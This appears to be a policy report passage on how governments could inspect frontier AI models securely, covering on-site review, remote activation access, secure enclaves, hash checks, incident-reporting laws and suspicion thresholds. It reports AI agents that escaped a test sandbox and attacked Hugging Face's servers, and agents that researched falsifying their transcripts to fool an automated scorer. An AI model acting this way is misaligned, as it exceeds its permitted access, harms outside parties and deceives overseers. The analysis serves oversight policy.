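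Governments have lost comparable secrets. In 2016 a CIA employee stole a large collection of the agency's hacking tools, which WikiLeaks began publishing the next year. CIA reviewers found that staff had shared administrators' passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on removable drives. They also said the CIA might still not have known about the theft if a foreign state had taken the tools and not published them. In January 2024 hackers got into a system where CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, collected chemical plants' security plans. CISA found no evidence that they had taken any data, but warned the companies anyway. These cases make it hard to assume that a government copy would be safe, although they don't show how often agencies lose secrets, and companies lose them too.

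Someone could also use an inspector's account to copy a model's abilities without taking its weights. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported that US security agencies warned in September that Chinese companies were copying American models through distillation, training one model on another's answers. An inspector's account with no safeguards and no limit on queries would be more useful to a thief than a customer's account would be.

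*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists stolen credentials and access that lasts too long among seven risks of outside evaluation. Google supported the work, which excluded government regulators, but a regulator's passwords are no harder to steal. Charnock and colleagues suggest simple precautions, such as temporary accounts that expire automatically and access limited to what each evaluator needs.

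### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

The other danger is that a government will use its access for something besides inspection. In 2026 the US Defense Department tried to force Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of Claude. That dispute was over contract terms, not inspection, but it shows that a government may try to override a developer's limits on how its model is used.

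The department had been using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, since March 2025. That autumn it told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out what followed:

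- On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.
- If it refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency.
- Alternatively, the department might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production, to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions.
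- Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and banned defence contractors from doing business with the company.

Two courts have since reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process before acting. She also found that the designation was arbitrary and broke the procurement statute Hegseth had relied on. She rejected a separation-of-powers claim.

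On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority also rejected the company's free-speech and due-process claims. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

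On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it. Because the government chose the designation over the Defense Production Act, neither court had to decide whether the government can use that law to force a developer to remove its restrictions.

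Judge Lin also found that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual. The company can't enforce them technically and can't directly observe how the department uses the model. Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic can't see them. A developer that handed an agency a working copy for inspection likewise couldn't tell whether the agency was testing the model or using it to hack a foreign ministry.

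A government that wants a powerful model can usually buy access to one, as the Defense Department did. The risk of misuse is therefore greatest for models that companies won't sell, such as unreleased models and versions without safeguards. Inspectors particularly want to test these models. An inspection law could ban using them for anything except inspection and keep the inspecting agency separate from the military and intelligence services. The June executive order instead gave the director of the NSA, which spies on foreign communications, the job of deciding which models the order covers.

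### Review on the company's premises

American courts have a well-tested way of letting one company's experts read another's source code. The federal court district that includes San Francisco publishes a model order for patent and trade-secret cases, which the parties can adapt. Under its rules:

- the expert reads the code on a secured computer in a secured room, with no internet or network connection, usually at the office of the owner's lawyers;
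- the expert can search the code but can't copy it onto any device;
- the expert can request paper copies of limited portions needed for court papers or testimony, but not just to read the code more comfortably;
- the expert's side must record who has inspected the code;
- the owner may watch the expert, but only to prevent unauthorised copying.

Most of these rules would work for an AI inspection, and the FRONTIER Act would let companies impose similar conditions on auditors. But while an expert can read code on a laptop, running a frontier model requires specialised machines that only the developer or its cloud provider is likely to have, so the inspector would depend on the developer to operate them.

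The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI shows a risk of doing an inspection on machines the developer provides. OpenAI gave the newspaper's lawyers and experts two virtual machines for searching its training data. In November 2024 the lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased their search data from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of it, but without the original folder structure and file names, so the experts had to redo a lot of work. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the newspaper's side had requested. An official inspector would want a backup of its work that the developer couldn't alter.

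An inspector on site can learn almost anything the company's own staff can, including by talking to them. But the inspector can't easily tell whether the company has hidden a log or loaded a different model.

The weights can stay on the company's servers throughout, but its research ideas are harder to protect. In a later report, RAND points out that such ideas can leak through conversations and visible screens. A waiting period before inspectors could join a competitor would help, though they would still remember one company's methods when they visit the next.

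### Remote access to activations

Inspectors can also study a model's activations remotely, through an interface that leaves the weights on the developer's servers. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service, already lets scientists study and change the activations of large open models that they could not run themselves. The service shows that remote study is practical, but it doesn't show that the method would keep secret weights from leaking, because anyone can download the weights of an open model.

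Security is harder because activations can reveal weights. Much of a model's computation is multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of weights. If a table takes lists of 10,000 numbers, anyone who sees the exact inputs and outputs for 10,000 sufficiently different lists can solve for every weight in it, just as two equations are enough to find two unknowns. An interface that returned every activation would therefore let its users reconstruct the weights over many queries.

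Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that even more limited access, to the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, can expose the model's size and architecture. The researchers who found this in 2024 also extracted the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20.

One solution is to run the calculations on the developer's computers and send the inspector only the results. The inspector could train a probe there and receive its scores but not the activations used to compute them. The developer could also limit how much data leaves. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight, so at a gigabyte a day a thief would need almost three years to copy it, or somewhat less if they compressed it first. That limit would still leave plenty of room for test scores and transcripts.

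The inspector can't use a technique that the interface doesn't support, and has to trust that the interface is connected to the right model. A visit is probably better for a first look at a strange incident, because the inspector can ask for a new tool and be there while an engineer builds it.

### Secure hardware

Some chips can run a program in a sealed area of memory, called a trusted execution environment or secure enclave, that even the machine's owner can't read. The chip can also sign a statement identifying exactly what software is running inside. In principle, this lets a developer and an inspector who don't trust each other run a test together.

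*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that runs audits inside an enclave. The enclave first proves that it is running software both sides can examine. The developer then sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends it the encrypted tests. The enclave decrypts both, runs the tests and releases a single overall result, along with digital fingerprints of the model and the tests. The auditor can therefore test the model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the questions.

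One experiment with this approach used a compressed version of a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The approach worked, but it was slow and expensive.

| | Secure enclave | Ordinary graphics chip |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |

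At those speeds, a 10-million-token test would take one enclave about two months, compared with 14 hours on the graphics chip. Most of the delay came from using ordinary processors. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that secure graphics chips could cut the overhead to about five times, but such chips could not yet be combined to run a model too large for one of them. The lower accuracy came largely from compressing the model to fit. An inspector would have to allow for that, because a compressed model might fail at something dangerous that the full version can do.

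The non-profit OpenMined ran an earlier trial in 2024 with Anthropic and what was then called the UK's AI Safety Institute. They used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, as a stand-in for a commercial one. Nobody has published a comparable trial in which a regulator tested a frontier model against the developer's wishes.

Secure hardware suits a regulator that has a fixed test and needs only a score. It's a poor tool for investigating an incident, because the inspector can't read an odd answer and decide what to ask next. The designers could let more information out, but the developer would learn something about the tests from every transcript they released.

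Both sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which was Amazon in the prototype. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack secure chips, and a single successful attack could expose both the weights and the tests. Running the same audit on chips from several manufacturers would make the result more trustworthy, but it would also give thieves more targets, since breaking any one of them would be enough.

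### Checking that the inspected model is the one in use

A developer could show inspectors a well-behaved model and run a different one. The usual remedy is a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing even one weight changes the hash completely, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights. A regulator could therefore record the hash of the model it inspected without holding anything worth stealing.

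The developer must then show that the machines serving customers use a file with the same hash, which secure hardware can do. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave runs a model only if its hash matches the audited model's, and each answer carries a signed link to the audit result.

Companies already sell related services. Microsoft's service runs a language model on secure hardware and lets outsiders check which versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions are approved, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Checking all three matters because new instructions can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights.

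Other methods don't need secure chips. An inspector can ask both models the same questions, but *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) notes that such comparisons test only behaviour, not how the provider produced the answers. Random spot checks are stronger. The inspector picks some of the answers customers received and has the approved model recalculate them under supervision. If the developer had used a different model for 1 percent of answers, and the check could recognise every false one, 300 random checks would detect the substitution about 95 percent of the time. In practice, small rounding differences between machines can make answers from the approved model look slightly wrong. A developer could also offer a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced an answer. This wouldn't require trust in a chip maker, but it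 is orders of magnitude slower than running the model normally.

Frequent updates make all of this harder because each new version has a new hash, even if the developer only compressed the old one to make it cheaper to run. Schnabl and colleagues' system can certify that a compressed model came from a particular original, but not that the two behave the same way.

Checking hashes also won't reveal models that the regulator doesn't know exist. If OpenAI had registered only its commercial models, every hash could have matched while its research model was breaking into Hugging Face. To find an undeclared model, inspectors would need to compare the developer's list of models with records of how its computers were used.

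### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemical companies faced a similar problem in the 1990s. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member country request a surprise "challenge inspection" of a site in another. International inspectors might then see trade secrets unrelated to weapons. The treaty therefore allows managed access, under which the inspected country can hide some things but must still help to resolve the suspicion.

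| What the treaty allows or requires | A possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| The country may cover sensitive equipment, remove papers and log off computers | Close files on unrelated models and research |
| It may limit tests of samples to whether listed chemicals are present | Report whether a model passed a test, without its activations |
| It may ask inspectors to choose a set number or share of buildings at random | Let inspectors choose a random sample of transcripts |
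| In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site | Show the most secret material to one or two engineers |
| It must make every reasonable effort to show that what it hid is unrelated to the suspected breach | Offer another way to answer the inspectors' question |

The duty in the last row is the most useful one to copy, because the company must make up for each thing it hides. If a developer refused to let inspectors query a model, for example, it would have to propose another test that could settle the matter. METR's investigators had no right to such an alternative at OpenAI.

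The US Senate added its own protections when it approved the treaty. No sample collected in the United States may go to a laboratory abroad, which is much like a rule that weights can't leave the developer's servers. If a site's owner refuses entry, officials need an administrative warrant for a routine inspection and a criminal warrant, based on probable cause, for a challenge inspection.

The comparison has limits. Chemical inspectors work from a list of banned substances, so a yes-or-no answer can be enough, whereas an AI inspector often doesn't know what to look for. The rules for challenge inspections are also largely untested, because no country requested one in the treaty's first 25 years.

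### Who keeps the log

Inspectors want to keep their tests secret from the developer, so EU officials can sometimes tell it to stop logging the inspectors' work. But without a log, the developer may miss theft or misuse of its model.

The company and the inspectors mostly need different records. To protect its weights, the company needs to know who logged in, when, which files they opened and how much data left the building. It rarely needs the wording of the inspectors' prompts. A law could require the company to keep the access records and encrypt the prompts with a key that only the inspectors hold. An independent official could keep a spare key and use it if there were signs of theft or misuse. The model court order similarly lets the code's owner watch for copying without giving it a right to study the expert's work.

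If prompts pass through the developer's ordinary servers, the developer could read them even if the log is encrypted. Inspectors who need secrecy would have to use secure hardware or assume that the developer has seen any test they run.

Inspectors can't keep every test secret forever, because a company facing a fine should be able to see the questions its model failed and argue that they were unfair. Inspectors could record a hash of the full set of tests beforehand, to prove later that they hadn't changed the questions, and then disclose only the questions they rely on. The rest would remain usable for the next inspection.

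## How much suspicion each form of access should require

The safer an inspection is for the developer, the less evidence a government should need before ordering one. But a threshold works only if officials can find evidence to meet it, and most of the evidence about a frontier developer is inside the company.

### Where suspicion can come from

Incident reports are the most obvious source of evidence, because the company has already looked into the problem and officials can check its account against the victim's. But if a company reports nothing, officials can't tell whether anything happened. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out in July 2026 that several developers, including Meta, had disclosed no escapes, which didn't mean there had been none. Meta disclosed one the next month.

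Whistleblowers can fill some of these gaps, since a good tip is specific enough for a regulator to know which logs to request. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents, if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that their company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Other employees, such as an engineer who comes across a problem during unrelated work, must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies.

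Officials can repeat outside tests, but they can't run them on a model that only the developer's staff use. The first outsider to learn what such a model can do may be its victim, as Hugging Face was.

Contradictions between a company's promises and its conduct are easy to find. In February 2026, critics accused OpenAI of releasing a model without following its own published safety plan. According to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the plan's wording was "ambiguous". The accusation would have justified requesting the release records but not the weights, because the dispute was over what a sentence meant. Treating every contradiction as grounds for inspection would also reward companies that promise very little.

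A refusal to answer is the hardest sign to interpret, since the company may be hiding something or may think the request is too broad. US courts don't let police treat a refusal to cooperate as suspicious in itself, because a right to refuse would then be worthless. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI after the break-in "to little avail". But a letter from individual members has no legal force, so a poor response to one proves very little. Refusing a narrow request after a neutral reviewer has upheld it is much more suspicious.

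### Incident definitions in California and New York

California relies heavily on information from others, because SB 53 gives officials no power to inspect a developer. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI objects that this leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, lists four kinds of incident:

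- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke that behaviour, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

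SB 53, like the FRONTIER Act, defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If a foreign spy agency stole a developer's best model, SB 53 would therefore require the developer to report the theft only if it led to physical injury or a catastrophe. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments had limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

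The law requires an incident report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists what officials would want to know about the Hugging Face break-in, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how OpenAI detected the breach, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. A report that met the legal minimum might answer none of these questions.

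Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries could alert officials to a dangerous research model before an incident. But Arnold and Llerena warn that requiring companies to report their assessments without setting a minimum standard gives them a reason to do fewer or weaker ones.

New York first defined incidents much more broadly. The RAISE Act as signed in December 2025 covered theft of weights, critical failures of a developer's controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request (AGORA, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025). Such an incident counted if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if it had injured nobody.

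New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced that list with California's definition. It kept a 72-hour deadline, which starts when the developer either decides that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has, so a company can't gain time by delaying its conclusion. The act also lets a new state office add reporting requirements by rule, including for follow-up information after an incident, so New York could ask for much of what California's short report omits. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

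### Whether California's definition covered the Hugging Face incident

On 10 August a California emergency official told lawmakers that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. KQED says this is because SB 53 excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only tests meant to provoke deception against the developer, and ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running, was a hacking test.

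A better explanation, from Arnold and Llerena, is that three of the four categories require actual harm of a kind that this incident didn't cause. The fourth, deception, would apply only if the incident met every part of its definition.

In July, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR has since found that agents researched how to falsify their transcripts because they wrongly believed the test's automated scorer would read them. This makes it easier to argue that the agents deceived OpenAI, though a lawyer could reply that fooling a scorer is not the same as subverting a developer's monitoring.

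The hardest part to satisfy is "materially increased catastrophic risk". SB 53 names autonomous cyberattacks as one way a catastrophe could happen, but Arnold and Llerena point out that the Hugging Face attack caused limited financial damage and no injuries, far short of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The state's conclusion is therefore defensible, though METR's evidence makes it less certain than it was in July.

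A more basic flaw is that officials often can't tell whether a model deceived its developer, or has become more dangerous, until they have the facts a report should provide. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected events, signs of advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, and security failures. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report but wouldn't be necessary. Because a basic report takes little work, they would save narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures. They would also give authorities investigative powers to get the details after a serious event.

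The emergency office defends the present definition, telling Mission Local that the law isn't meant to catch all security breaches at AI developers. That is reasonable for phishing emails and stolen laptops, but a model breaking into another company isn't a routine breach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a largely favourable review of SB 53, also concludes that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Even OpenAI, which opposed an earlier and stricter California bill, now wants SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). The federal government hasn't filled the gap. Its voluntary framework has no public standard for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

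### Reasonable grounds in Canada and complaints in South Korea

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have let officials act on evidence without waiting for a listed incident. The minister could have ordered a company to audit itself or hire an independent auditor if the minister had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the company might be breaking certain requirements. This is according to a summary that a speaker read out in a debate transcript on openparliament.ca.

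The Library of Parliament explains that the minister could also order a company to stop using a high-impact system, given reasonable grounds to believe that the system created a serious risk of imminent harm. An audit required equally strong evidence, but about the company's conduct rather than the system's danger. This distinction is sensible because a careful company can still build a dangerous system.

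Canadian courts treat "reasonable grounds to believe" as a higher standard than "reasonable grounds to suspect", so one odd test result might not have been enough for an audit under the bill. The bill lapsed in January 2025, before any court could interpret it.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, seems to set a much lower threshold. Article 40 lets the science ministry carry out "fact-finding investigations" of AI companies, and the minister can order a company to suspend or correct what it is doing, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. Companies worried that a report alone, such as a claim that AI-generated content lacked a watermark, could start an investigation. Asia Economy's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reported fears that a single investigation could cripple a startup. The government promised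 exceptions, but companies complained that it had set no clear criteria for them.

The ministry is deferring investigations and fines for at least a year outside exceptional cases, according to the US International Trade Administration. The law caps fines at 30 million won, or about $20,000 (Park, 2026). A fine that small would matter little to a frontier developer, so any real pressure would have to come from the minister's orders.

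A warning sign should count for less the more often it appears when nothing is wrong. A complaint, for example, is a weak reason to inspect if competitors and annoyed customers also complain about good companies.

### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 1 percent of frontier models have a serious hidden problem, and that a warning sign, such as a detailed complaint from an employee, appears for 80 percent of those models and 5 percent of the rest.

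Out of 10,000 models, 100 would have the problem, and 80 of those would show the sign. Of the 9,900 models without the problem, 495 would also show the sign. That makes 575 models with the sign, of which 80 would have the problem, so the sign raises the chance that a model has the problem from 1 percent to about 14 percent.

Whether that is enough depends on what officials want to do. One simple rule is that access is worth its cost when

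p × d × H > C

p is the chance of a serious hidden problem, d is how much this form of access raises the chance of finding it, H is the harm that finding it would prevent, and C is the cost of access, including the risk of leaks. In this example, H is $10 billion.

| | Review on the developer's premises | Taking a copy as well |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of finding the problem (d) | 0.30 | 0.05 more |
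| Cost (C) | $7 million | $198 million more |
| Chance of a problem needed to justify this step (p) | About 0.2% | About 40% |

Giving inspectors a copy of the model's weights adds little to what they can find, because they can run nearly all the same tests on the developer's machines. It adds a lot to the expected cost, because someone might steal the copy. For example, a 2 percent chance of a theft that did $9.9 billion of harm would cost $198 million on average.

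At 14 percent suspicion, the on-premises review has an expected benefit of about $417 million and costs $7 million. Copying the weights as well would add about $70 million in benefit but cost another $198 million, so officials should do the review without copying the weights.

An agency that compares the copy with doing nothing will overstate the copy's value, because it credits the copy with everything inspectors could have found on the premises. The review and the copy together cost $205 million and have a 35 percent chance of finding a problem if there is one, so by that comparison they are worth it whenever the chance of a problem is above about 6 percent.

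Stronger evidence of a problem could justify copying the weights. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise the chance of a problem from 14 to about 72 percent, although a news story that repeated the employee's complaint wouldn't be independent. Evidence that the developer was showing inspectors a false model could also justify a copy, because a copy would then reveal much more than a visit. If the copy added 0.30 to the chance of finding the problem instead of 0.05, officials could justify it when the chance of a problem was only about 7 percent. An agency that wants the weights should therefore have to show both why it suspects the developer and why it can't rely on the developer's machines.

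On these figures, the on-premises review is worthwhile even at a 1 percent chance of a problem, before any warning sign has appeared, which supports routine inspection. But if officials would normally see the sign and it is absent, the chance falls to about 0.21 percent, slightly below the 0.23 percent needed to justify the review. For a chatbot with millions of users, a lack of complaints is some reassurance. The absence of warning signs means much less for a model used only inside a company, because they may never reach officials. The argument for inspecting without suspicion is therefore strongest for internal models.

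### What the formula omits

Nobody knows the true inputs, and the answer depends heavily on them. If the harm averted were $1 billion, the on-premises review would be worthwhile only if the chance of a problem were at least 2.3 percent, so officials would have to wait for a warning sign. Taking a copy at the same cost wouldn't be worthwhile even if they were certain of a problem.

The formula also leaves out rights. At 14 percent, about six in seven inspected companies would have no serious problem, and the intrusion on them counts only as part of the $7 million. US courts don't define probable cause as a percentage, but 14 percent may well fall short of a "fair probability". Requiring probable cause for every on-premises review could therefore block inspections worth many times their cost. A neutral inspection plan of the kind the Supreme Court accepted in *Camara* avoids that problem while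 still limiting officials' choice of target.

Deterrence could justify requiring either less suspicion or more, because the prospect of inspection may make companies more careful or may lead them to write less down. Arnold and Llerena note that under voluntary reporting, companies that share information face more scrutiny than those that don't.

Officials can abuse the formula too. An agency that wanted a company's weights could claim that the harm at stake was $100 billion, and the threshold for a copy would fall from about 40 percent to 4 percent. A legislature should therefore set the thresholds in advance rather than let agencies calculate them for each company.

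The order of the percentages is a useful guide, though they are not legal standards. Officials should need no suspicion to query a model or read its safety records under a published plan. They should need specific facts about the company before searching researchers' messages or other records outside the plan. Fine-tuning is harder to place, because it is the best way to find hidden abilities but can also produce a more dangerous model. A plan could allow fine-tuning on the developer's systems if it set out the tests and required inspectors to delete the altered model. To obtain a copy of the weights, officials should have to show a judge probable cause and explain why an inspection on the premises wouldn't work.

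### One break-in under the five positions

Suppose a developer's internal model breaks into another company's servers during a test. The victim publishes its evidence, and a few days later the developer admits its model was responsible. The attack has stopped and injured nobody. The table shows what each position would allow, assuming a legislature had passed any law that position needs.

| Position | Before the break-in becomes public | After the developer admits it | Who decides |
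|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | Whatever tests the developer has agreed to | An outside investigation, possibly within days, on agreed questions | The developer |
| Warrants and individual suspicion | Documents that an agency can subpoena | A search of the relevant logs and queries to the model, once a judge approves | A judge |
| Escalating powers | Requests for documents, and tests if the model's risks justify them | Further requests, then tests of the model, over weeks or months | The regulator, with court review afterwards |
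| Independent auditors | Continuing checks of internal models, with a report at least every six months | An extra assessment, with supporting materials for officials who request them | The auditor, or the official who orders the assessment |
| Standing access | Inspectors read alerts and test results as they arrive | Inspectors start the same day, already knowing the systems | The regulator, or a judge if the developer refuses entry |

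Once the developer has admitted the break-in, the level of suspicion required hardly matters, because the victim's evidence would satisfy almost any standard for reading the relevant logs. The positions still differ on speed and on who chooses the questions. Under voluntary access, the developer can keep its own mistakes out of the investigation, while a judge or regulator could begin with them.

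What a law covers may matter more than how much suspicion it requires. The EU's powers would be in doubt if a developer had never intended to sell its model. The FRONTIER Act's auditors would have no duty to examine a model trained with too little computing power. In the United States today, officials would mostly have to rely on subpoenas, because Congress hasn't created an inspection power for a judge to enforce.

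Because p is the chance of a serious problem that officials haven't yet found, the admission of this one doesn't raise p to almost 100 percent, and so doesn't justify taking a copy. Officials can learn why the developer missed the problem from logs and interviews. A copy would be easier to justify if the logs suggested that the model had other dangerous abilities and the developer wouldn't let inspectors test for them.

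The choice of position matters much more before the break-in becomes public, because only auditors or resident inspectors would have a good chance of seeing the early alerts. A yearly visit under a neutral inspection plan would probably come at the wrong time. In OpenAI's case, 60 days passed between the agents' first messages to one another and the attack on Hugging Face, so a single visit on a random day of the year would have had about a one-in-six chance of falling in that period.
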